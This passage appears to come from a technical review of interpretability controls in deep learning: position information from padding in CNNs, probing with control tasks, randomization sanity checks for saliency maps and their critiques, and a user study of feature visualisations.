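| Readout alone, two rows of zeros | 0.397 | 0.380 | 0.214 |
| VGG16 with its padding | 0.742 | 0.814 | 0.405 |
| VGG16 without padding | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.011 |

The results for the padded readout show that zeros at the border can provide some position information without any pretrained network, but not that the readout can locate features throughout the picture. On a grid of 28 columns, an output that is low in the first column, high in the last and constant in between already has a rank correlation of 0.45 with the ramp.

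The drop in VGG16 from 0.742 to 0.381 is harder to interpret, because removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps. Each unpadded 3×3 convolution cuts one row or column from every side. In the standard VGG16, the maps of the fifth block would shrink from 14×14 to 2×2 before the researchers stretched them to 28×28. The later layers would also receive combinations of features that did not occur in training. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of position information and damage to the rest of the network.

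The remaining 0.381 can't come from the border. An unpadded network turns a white image into uniform feature maps, so its correlation on such images must be zero. On photographs, composition probably helps, because conspicuous objects tend to be near the centre. A feature with a large receptive field can therefore indicate the left side of the picture by responding to an object on the right side of its field.

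Islam and colleagues also trained VGG networks from scratch, with and without padding, on two tasks that depend on position. Without padding, the F-measure for finding conspicuous objects fell from 0.78 to 0.36 on one test collection. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 23.1% to 12.3%. Removing padding also shrinks the feature maps, which affects both results, so the drops don't by themselves show that the networks needed position information.

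Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured this side effect in a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They placed a CIFAR10 image in one cell of an otherwise empty 7×7 canvas and trained a VGG-11 to segment it. On a black canvas, the overlap score was 64.1% with padding and 9.2% without. Restoring the size of the maps by interpolation, still without padding, raised the score to 61.9%. On a white canvas, the three scores were 58.6%, 9.6% and 49.2%. The smaller maps therefore caused most of the loss, and probably much of the loss in the 2020 experiments too.

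The follow-up also avoids removing the padding from a trained network, because the researchers trained a separate five-layer VGG for each type of padding. They then froze each network and fitted a readout to its last layer. Circular padding copies values from the opposite edge, replicate padding repeats the edge value, and reflect padding mirrors the values near the edge. Partial convolution pads with zeros but rescales the result to compensate for the zeros.

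| Padding | Horizontal ramp | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Partial convolution | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replicate | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflect | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

This is better evidence that zeros provide position information, because each network had the same padding in training and at test time. But the unpadded network still keeps half of the correlation for the ramp and nearly three quarters of that for the Gaussian. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the composition of the photographs. Islam and colleagues also note that interpolation shifts features slightly, by amounts that vary across the image, and that a network could use these shifts to help infer position.

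Reflect padding is a better null condition than no padding for testing whether a task needs the position information from zero-padding. It keeps the feature maps at full size but yields about as little position information as no padding. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, a modern segmentation network scored 74.0% with zero-padding, 73.9% with reflect padding and 69.1% with none. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%. The network evidently benefits from padding, but on this task it hardly matters whether the padding consists of zeros.

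On two collections of textures, reflect padding did better than zero-padding by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three networks. The researchers suggest that position doesn't help networks recognise textures. Another possible reason is that a mirrored border continues the texture, while a border of zeros interrupts it.

### Learned or built in

The ramp that Islam and colleagues use as a target is the same for every image, so a readout that learns it will also succeed on new images. They describe it as a type of random label because it is unrelated to the image's content, but it follows a rule, unlike Zhang and colleagues' labels. Islam and colleagues are right that the high test scores rule out overfitting to noise, but the target contains no noise to overfit.

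Shuffling the ramp's values afresh for every image would be a closer equivalent of random labels. The readout could then do no better than a constant guess. As a readout study, the experiment supports the claim that position can be recovered from the feature maps, but it does not show whether the classifier uses position.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the position information comes from training. The averaging filter in the example above wasn't trained, and a random filter would also usually give different values at the border and in the middle of a white image. The 2020 experiments don't include the control that would test this, a VGG16 with random weights, the usual padding and a newly fitted readout. If that network also reached 0.742 on the ramp, training on ImageNet would have added nothing to what the readout can recover.

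Islam and colleagues also trained one VGG network to find conspicuous objects and another to segment images, then repeated the readout experiment. For the ramp, the correlation was 0.969 with the object network and 0.982 with the segmentation network, against 0.742 with the network trained on ImageNet. For the stripes, it was 0.667 with the object network, 0.810 with the segmentation network and 0.405 with the ImageNet network. All three networks have the same architecture and padding, so training affects how much position information a small readout can recover. These results don't show whether training on ImageNet raises or lowers that amount compared with random weights.

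Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, ran the untrained control on a related task. They pasted an image onto a black canvas and tested whether a network could tell if it was at the top left or the bottom right. They compared networks with frozen random weights, frozen ImageNet weights and weights trained from scratch on the task, at varying distances from the border. They conclude that convolutional networks can learn filters that respond only at particular places, and that the large receptive fields of modern networks let border effects reach far into the image.

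Their design separates what the architecture supplies from what training adds, which the ramp experiment doesn't. But choosing between two corners requires much less precise information than drawing a ramp. A feature that differs between the two corners is enough to choose between them, so success with random weights would not imply a high correlation on the ramp task.

Kayhan and van Gemert also point out that with ordinary padding, some filter weights never cover the pixels at the image's edge. With one column of zeros on each side, the right-hand weights of a 3×3 filter never cover the leftmost column of the image, because the filter would have to be centred on the added zeros, with its left-hand weights outside the padded image. A filter that relies on those right-hand weights to detect something will miss it in that column. With two columns of zeros on each side, every weight covers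 every pixel. They found that this padding helps networks learn from little data.

Padding with a second row of zeros makes more position information recoverable because it gives a readout more signs of where the border is. The wider padding also allows a filter to detect the same pattern everywhere, so a network can contain more position information and still depend less on where an object lies.

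### Position after global average pooling

In their study of global average pooling, Islam and colleagues directly tested whether a network can signal position by which channels respond. They placed a CIFAR10 image in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. One version used the pooled values directly as the scores for the cells. The other shuffled the pooled values and then passed them to a final linear layer. They also trained both versions to name the object instead of the cell. The table gives the accuracies (in per cent) with zero-padding.

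| Grid | Chance for location | Location, intact | Location, shuffled | Object, intact | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5×5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7×7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

The perfect scores show that pooling doesn't have to remove position. They show only what these networks can fit, because the researchers trained them to report location. The researchers also mention experiments on ordinary pretrained networks, where position could also be recovered as long as the channels kept their order.

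They conclude that information about position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while information about the object largely does not. The second claim goes too far, because the network was trained with the shuffle in place and its earlier layers could adapt to it. For instance, they could encode the answer in the overall strength of the pooled values, which shuffling doesn't change. This would also explain how the shuffled network located the image far above chance. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the channels of a normally trained network only at test time, its accuracy fell to about chance. An ordinary classifier therefore relies heavily on the order of its channels, although a network can learn to work without it.

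The same study offers some evidence that networks use position. An ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same answer for only 70.1% of CIFAR-100 images when the researchers shifted them by up to eight pixels. When they trained it to produce similar pooled features for two different crops of the same photograph, agreement rose to 85.6% and accuracy stayed at 72.6%. At least some of the network's sensitivity to position was therefore unnecessary for the task.

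Shifting an image also moves its content relative to the pooling grid, so absolute position may not explain all the changed answers. In a more specific test on segmentation networks, disabling the channels identified as carrying position harmed the predictions more than disabling randomly chosen channels did. The random channels are a useful null condition because removing any channels might do some damage.

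### Control tasks

A readout may succeed because the network has made the information easy to extract or because the readout has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to examine this in language models. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a recurrent network that produces a vector for each word based on its context, and trained readouts to predict each word's part of speech from its vector.

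In the control task, every word gets a randomly chosen part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. For instance, "dog" might always count as a preposition. A readout can do well on new sentences only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The readout's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels differ from Zhang and colleagues' in the same way as the ramp does. The labels are assigned to words rather than to separate examples, so the readout can apply what it memorised to new text. The table gives some of their results in per cent, with control accuracies calculated from the selectivities where necessary. The untrained version puts a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

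| Features | Readout | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the readout raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The more powerful readout's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the readout can memorise much more by itself. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten improved selectivity, but dropout, the usual way of restricting such readouts, didn't do so reliably.

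The untrained features do almost as well as ELMo's second layer on parts of speech, so judging by accuracy alone, training the recurrent layers seems to have contributed almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang argue that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a readout that does equally well there must draw more on what the network has learned about grammar. This is reasonable, but it also means that the control score depends on the features as well as the readout.

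*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem when control accuracy fell substantially after the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one. Accuracy should have stayed the same if it measured only the readout's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one random tag per word can produce a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a readout can describe the labels instead of relying on accuracy, and reports that this needs less tuning. Control tasks have nevertheless remained a common baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one.

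A control task for the ramp could assign a random value to each of the 784 cells in the 28×28 grid and use the same values for every image. Low accuracy would show that the readout recovers a smooth position signal but can't pick out individual cells. High accuracy would mean that the feature maps identify each cell very precisely, because the readout is an unpadded convolution, which can't memorise the pattern by itself since it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Subtracting this score from the ramp score would therefore penalise the networks that encode position best, so an untrained network is a more useful control here.

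Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, fitted linear readouts to the layers of pretrained vision transformers to predict ImageNet classes, reaching accuracies of up to 85.5%. As a control, he permuted the training labels but left the test labels unchanged, and accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 0.20% (chance is 0.1%).

This check is useful for finding errors such as an overlap between the training and test data, but it is a poor measure of how much the readout itself contributes to the score. Even a readout that had memorised every random training label would score at chance on new images. Hewitt and Liang's task avoids this limitation because words from the training sentences reappear in the test sentences.

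In his other control, which concerns position, Krishna Kumar trained readouts to reconstruct each patch's original input vector from the features of a later layer. He then shuffled the target patches, using a new order for each image, and left the features in place. The error rose almost to that of a readout that always outputs zeros, which shows that the original readouts relied on features and patches being in matching places. The small remaining advantage may come from statistics that shuffling doesn't change, such as an image's average patch.

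But a transformer passes its input forward through shortcuts, so an untrained one would probably also allow some reconstruction. Transformers also get position from a different source. A convolutional network gets it from padding, while a vision transformer normally adds a position encoding, a separate vector for each place, to the patches. When Krishna Kumar set these vectors to zero in the trained transformers, their accuracy on ImageNet fell almost to chance. Like removing VGG16's padding after training, this shows that position was "used", but not that it was "needed".

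## Randomizing the model to test saliency maps

An untrained network is a useful control for saliency maps as well as for readouts. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed saliency maps for trained networks, randomized the networks, and computed the maps again for the same images. If a map hardly changes when a network loses everything it has learned, the map can't explain what the network learned. One of their two tests uses random labels, an idea they took from Zhang and colleagues.

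### Seven kinds of map

Let S(x) be a network's score for one class on image x. The gradient ∂S/∂x contains one number for each input value, which measures how fast the score rises as that value increases. In the table, ⊙ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel, and x̄ is a baseline image, usually black. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer.

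| Method | Map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x |
| Gradient times input | x ⊙ ∂S/∂x |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x̄) ⊙ the average of ∂S/∂x along the straight line from x̄ to x |
| SmoothGrad | the average of another map E over noisy copies of the image, (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ) |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back |
| Grad-CAM | max(Σₖ αₖAᵏ, 0), where αₖ is the mean of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions |
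| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM ⊙ guided backpropagation |

Integrated gradients can give a pixel importance even where the score has stopped rising with the pixel's value. Suppose a score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the pixel's value is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give this pixel no importance. Between a baseline of 0 and the value 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the difference between the scores at 2 and at 0. In general, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the values in the map add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

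Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer, so its maps are blurry patches. Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures, often with clean outlines of the object, which is probably one reason it is popular.

### New weights and permuted labels

Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized layers from the top, next to the output, down until no trained weights remained, recomputing the saliency maps at each step. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others trained. For ImageNet they used a trained Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a perceptron, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST.

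For the test with permuted labels, they shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained new networks to over 95% training accuracy, which is possible because such networks can memorise random labels. They then compared these networks' saliency maps for the test images with the maps that networks trained on the true labels gave for the same images.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, once keeping the signs of the map's values and once using their absolute values. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small windows of two maps, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG). As a check, they compared gradient-based maps of 50 photographs with noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

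### What changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks, however many layers were random. For example, in an Inception v4 trained to estimate children's age from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from the one produced with completely random weights.

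Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps of one photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps would look much the same to a viewer, although they no longer agreed with the originals about which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

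The results with permuted labels were similar but less clear-cut. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still had positive values over most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the structural similarity of its maps stayed about as high as for the two methods that failed, but Adebayo and colleagues still count it as passing. This may be reasonable, since two blurry maps can look alike in most small windows even if they highlight different regions, but it suggests that a single similarity score isn't enough to decide whether a method passes.

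The test with permuted labels also needs some care because a network trained on random labels still learns features from the images. If this network and the one trained on the true labels both respond to the strokes of a digit, some similarity between their saliency maps may be correct. But *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, defines the test so that a strong method should produce maps with low similarity between the two networks.

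### Why an untrained network still outlines the object

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that change little after randomization with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. The output can seem to explain a prediction because people usually expect to find the evidence at an object's edges.

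They also show how a convolution can produce such a map without training, using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In a one-dimensional version, a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, 1 and −2 moves along the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. Where the brightness is a uniform b, the filter gives 2b + b − 2b = b, which is positive. At the two positions beside the edge, it gives 2 + 1 − 6 = −3 and 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, and the ReLU turns both into zero.

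The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to outputs above zero. Away from the edge, this is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 on both the dark and bright sides. For the four pixels around the edge, it is −1, −2, 2 and 3. The gradient map therefore shows the edge but not the brightness, even though the filter is untrained.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient changes a great deal when they randomize a deep network. For guided backpropagation, they cite a theoretical finding that the method partly reconstructs the input image, even when the weights are random.

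Gradient times input keeps the object visible for a simpler reason, which is easiest to see on a sparse image. An example is a three-by-three picture of the digit 1, with a middle column of 1s (white) on a background of 0s (black).

| Pixel | Image | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of stroke | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Middle of stroke | 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
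| Bottom of stroke | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Six background pixels | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |

Both products show a 1, whatever the gradients are, because multiplying by zero removes the background. The rank correlation is only 0.15 for the signed values but 0.98 for the absolute values, since in both maps the absolute values of the three stroke pixels rank above six tied zeros.

The same calculation works for larger images. If a share p of the pixels is non-zero and equally bright, and the two gradients are unrelated, the expected rank correlation of the absolute products is about

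3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²).

About a fifth of the pixels in an MNIST digit are non-zero, which gives an agreement of 0.98. If half were non-zero, it would still be 0.86. Unrelated gradients can therefore produce nearly perfect agreement on MNIST. Pure noise, which gave values near zero, is the wrong baseline for this method because it doesn't contain the digit. The image multiplied by random numbers is a better one. Adebayo and colleagues also ran that experiment and found that the input's structure dominates the product, especially in sparse images.

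The example also covers integrated gradients if the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the baseline is black, because the gradient is then the same all along the line. (Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of 1/2 for this case. It must be a slip, since the values would then add up to only half the difference in scores.)

The way pixels are coded can determine whether gradient times input highlights the digit or the background. Suppose black is −1 and white is 0, and the first layer's constants compensate for the shift, so the network gives the same scores as before. The gradients stay the same, but the products are now zero on the white stroke and non-zero in the black background. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, which found that a constant shift of this kind changes the output of several saliency methods.

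### Signs and zeros

The dispute over integrated gradients began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines those features.

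Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, traced the result for integrated gradients to an analysis that ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attributions must be zero because the pixels equal the baseline. When they kept the signs and left out those pixels, the maps of the random and trained networks were uncorrelated.

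The arithmetic of the sparse image supports Sundararajan and Taly, and Adebayo and colleagues accepted the point about signs by reporting both correlations in their later paper. But the reply applies only to the map's numerical values. Many people view a saliency map as a picture of bright and dark regions, and that picture still shows the bird or the digit when the model's weights are random. Sundararajan and Taly say that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference.

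### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may stay the same after randomization because the correct map stays the same. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, correct maps for the random and trained networks both highlight it, so their similarity shows nothing about the method. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they show one object near the centre.

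They put this in causal terms. The task influences both the trained network and the choice of test images, so it confounds the effect of training on the map. To remove the confounding, they average over tasks. If M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network and S(x; M) is now the saliency map for image x, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(task = t | image = x).

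The original test includes only the ordinary task in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks where trained and random networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.

In another experiment, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, both with 99% test accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The researchers also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of five classes. After they trained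 a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. Maps from a random ResNet18 and from one trained on ordinary ImageNet highlighted both.

This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, because one task on which the map changes is enough. The evidence consists of example maps rather than measurements over many images, but the correct answer is known for these examples. The original result still matters for anyone inspecting a network trained on ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network give the same map for the same photograph of a bird, the map doesn't help to tell them apart, whether the cause is the method or the photograph.

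Yona and Greenfeld accept that one shouldn't use a method that ignores the model. But they conclude that the test may be too easy when the tasks are chosen well, because both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then pass.

### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between two kinds of test. In one, they blurred the regions a map marked as most important, one after another, and measured how fast the predicted class's score fell. On three convolutional networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the other, the randomization test,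 guided backpropagation does worse than those three.

They give two explanations. One concerns the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, the part of SSIM that matters here is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, this is about 0.5. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each map doubles the variances but leaves the covariance alone, so the value falls to 0.25. The noisier maps get a better score in the randomization test, although they contain no more information about the network. Maps of pure noise score best of all. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so the gradient may owe part of its good result to this.

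The other explanation is that randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower layers detecting the same features. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomization. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry features past the randomized layer. Binder and colleagues replaced the weights of one late convolution in a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores and that the LRP maps barely changed. A nearly unchanged map is correct in this case because the network had changed little.

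Strong activations also tend to keep their influence in networks without shortcuts. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least K times as large as any in another, and that the next layer weights them all with random numbers around zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, with γ = √(number of weak / number of strong).

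For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones, it rises to 25%. The regions that activate the lower layers most strongly will therefore usually dominate the map even when all the layers above are random.

These arguments work well against ranking saliency methods by how fast their maps change near the top of the cascade. They are less convincing as a defence of guided backpropagation, because its maps had hardly changed even at the end of the cascade, when no trained weights were left.

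The blurring test also favors maps that mark edges, including those from a plain edge detector, because blurring removes edges and fine detail but does little to a clear sky. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of guided backpropagation's success depends on information about the network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 changes with what replaces the deleted pixels. They prove that this happens even in linear models. There, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods if zeros replace the pixels, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are among the best if one adds uniform noise instead.

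Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their blurring test is imperfect and agree that new weights should change an explanation. They recommend using the randomization test only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions of the test. One, the smooth version, randomizes the model from the bottom layer up and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparison. With less noise, gradient and SmoothGrad maps looked considerably more similar before and after randomization, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.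 Noise therefore explains part of the gradient's advantage, but apparently not most of the difference between methods.

The efficient version doesn't compare two maps at all. It sorts a map's values into bins, and calculates the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

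The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a good map should become more disordered. With this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original result.

Entropy ignores where the values are, so without the similarity measure the test can miss a change in what a map highlights. If a map highlights a bird's beak before randomization and a patch of sky afterwards, with the same set of values, its score is zero, as if nothing had changed. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a method that assigns random values. It usually scored lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored even lower than this control.

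They also measured the reliability of the three tests by checking whether the results stay stable under tiny changes to images or weights and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability averaged over their 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods is 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The original is never the best of the three, but the improvement is small and often within the variation between runs. They conclude that all the saliency methods they tested respond to the weights to some degree, and so pass a yes-or-no test, but all score poorly in absolute terms.

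### Choosing measures and baselines

Recent studies still disagree about which measure to use. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps of a vision transformer before and after full randomization. The network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the rank correlation between patches was negative. The top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance.

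Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the values are positive and differ little from each other. The maps (5, 6, 5) and (6, 5, 6), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.985, although each is high exactly where the other is low. Someone using only this measure would have rejected a map that in fact changed completely. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports rank correlation after full randomization instead. But its rank correlation uses absolute values, so the problem with sparse images can still arise for any method that multiplies by the input.

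A better baseline may help more than a better measure. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather predictions by graph networks, randomizes the weights with five seeds. It compares the random networks' maps with the trained network's maps, with each other and with the input. If the trained network's map resembles a random network's map as closely as two random networks' maps resemble each other, training has had little effect on the map. Contrary to its reputation, integrated gradients did fairly well on these tests. This is consistent with Yona and Greenfeld's point that results depend on the task.

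Another useful test would compare two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. A method that picks up what both networks learned should produce more similar maps for these two networks than for a trained network and a random one. A method that outputs noise would fail this test, because its maps would be equally dissimilar for every pair.

### What passing and failing establish

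A method that gives the same map after all the weights have changed is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the weights. For example, a hospital can't use a map that an untrained network also produces to find out whether its own network has learned to recognise a disease or only a label printed on the X-rays. The conclusion is strongest if the whole network was random, the comparison kept the signs of the maps' values, and a trained and a random network should respond to different parts of the image for the task tested.

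A partial failure is less informative, and its meaning depends on which layers were randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, barely changed when the last three layers of a VGG16 were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those layers turn features into class scores, so the maps may still show which features the earlier layers detected, but they can hardly explain why the network predicted one class over another.

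Researchers sometimes conclude too much when a saliency method passes the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed after randomization and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Playing the network backward* is more careful about the gradient and Grad-CAM, whose maps changed most on convolutional networks. It notes that a map can be sensitive to randomization without being faithful, that is, without correctly showing what the network's prediction depends on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

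Designing a method to pass the tests carries a similar risk. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the digit disappears from the map of a network trained on random labels. This removes a misleading picture but doesn't show that the map for a normally trained network is right. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method's settings on the randomization test may select for noisier maps. At the extreme, a program could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise. Its maps would change completely with new weights or permuted labels, so they would pass both tests without explaining anything.

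## What feature visualisations can and cannot establish

Unlike saliency maps, which concern single predictions, feature visualisations concern what one unit responds to in general. The unit is usually a whole feature map, and its activation is the mean over all positions.

### Two ways of making the picture

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation. If a(x) is the activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and η and λ set the size of the step and the weight of the penalty, each step is

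x ← x + η ∂/∂x [a(x) − λR(x)].

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) illustrates feature visualisation with an image that develops from noise over 2,048 steps. Without restrictions, optimisation often produces a noise-like pattern that excites the unit but means nothing to people. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly as they optimise it.

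These restrictions affect what appears in the picture. Suppose a unit takes three pixels with values between 0 and 1 and subtracts the first from the third. Its gradient is −1, 0, 1. Starting from the noise 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and moving in steps of 0.1, the image reaches 0, 0.4, 1 after five steps. The middle pixel stays at 0.4 because it doesn't affect the unit's output. A mild penalty on differences between neighbours would move it to 0.5 and produce a smooth ramp from black to white, with a grey middle that comes from the penalty.

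The alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. These look natural, but they also contain whatever usually accompanies the relevant feature. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, the search will return photographs of dogs' faces. Supporters of activation maximisation argue that it can separate the feature from what accompanies it, because it adds only what raises the activation.

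### How much people learn from the pictures

Borowski and colleagues showed people either synthetic or natural images that strongly excited a unit, then asked them which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones. But the task may favour natural images, because someone who mistakes an eye detector for a face detector will still choose correctly if the photograph that excites the unit contains a face.

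In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task in which this mistake should matter more. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought excited it more. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers completed all five. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with two standard errors. Guessing would give 50%.

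| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Natural | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Both kinds | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

The last row shows that the pictures helped by about 7 points rather than 17. Even without references, people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the one whose square hides the less varied patch. The synthetic images therefore gave people some information about the unit, but the experiment provides no evidence that they isolate causes better than photographs do. The experiment also covers only one network and one size of square, and that square may be too large to distinguish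 an eye from the area around it.

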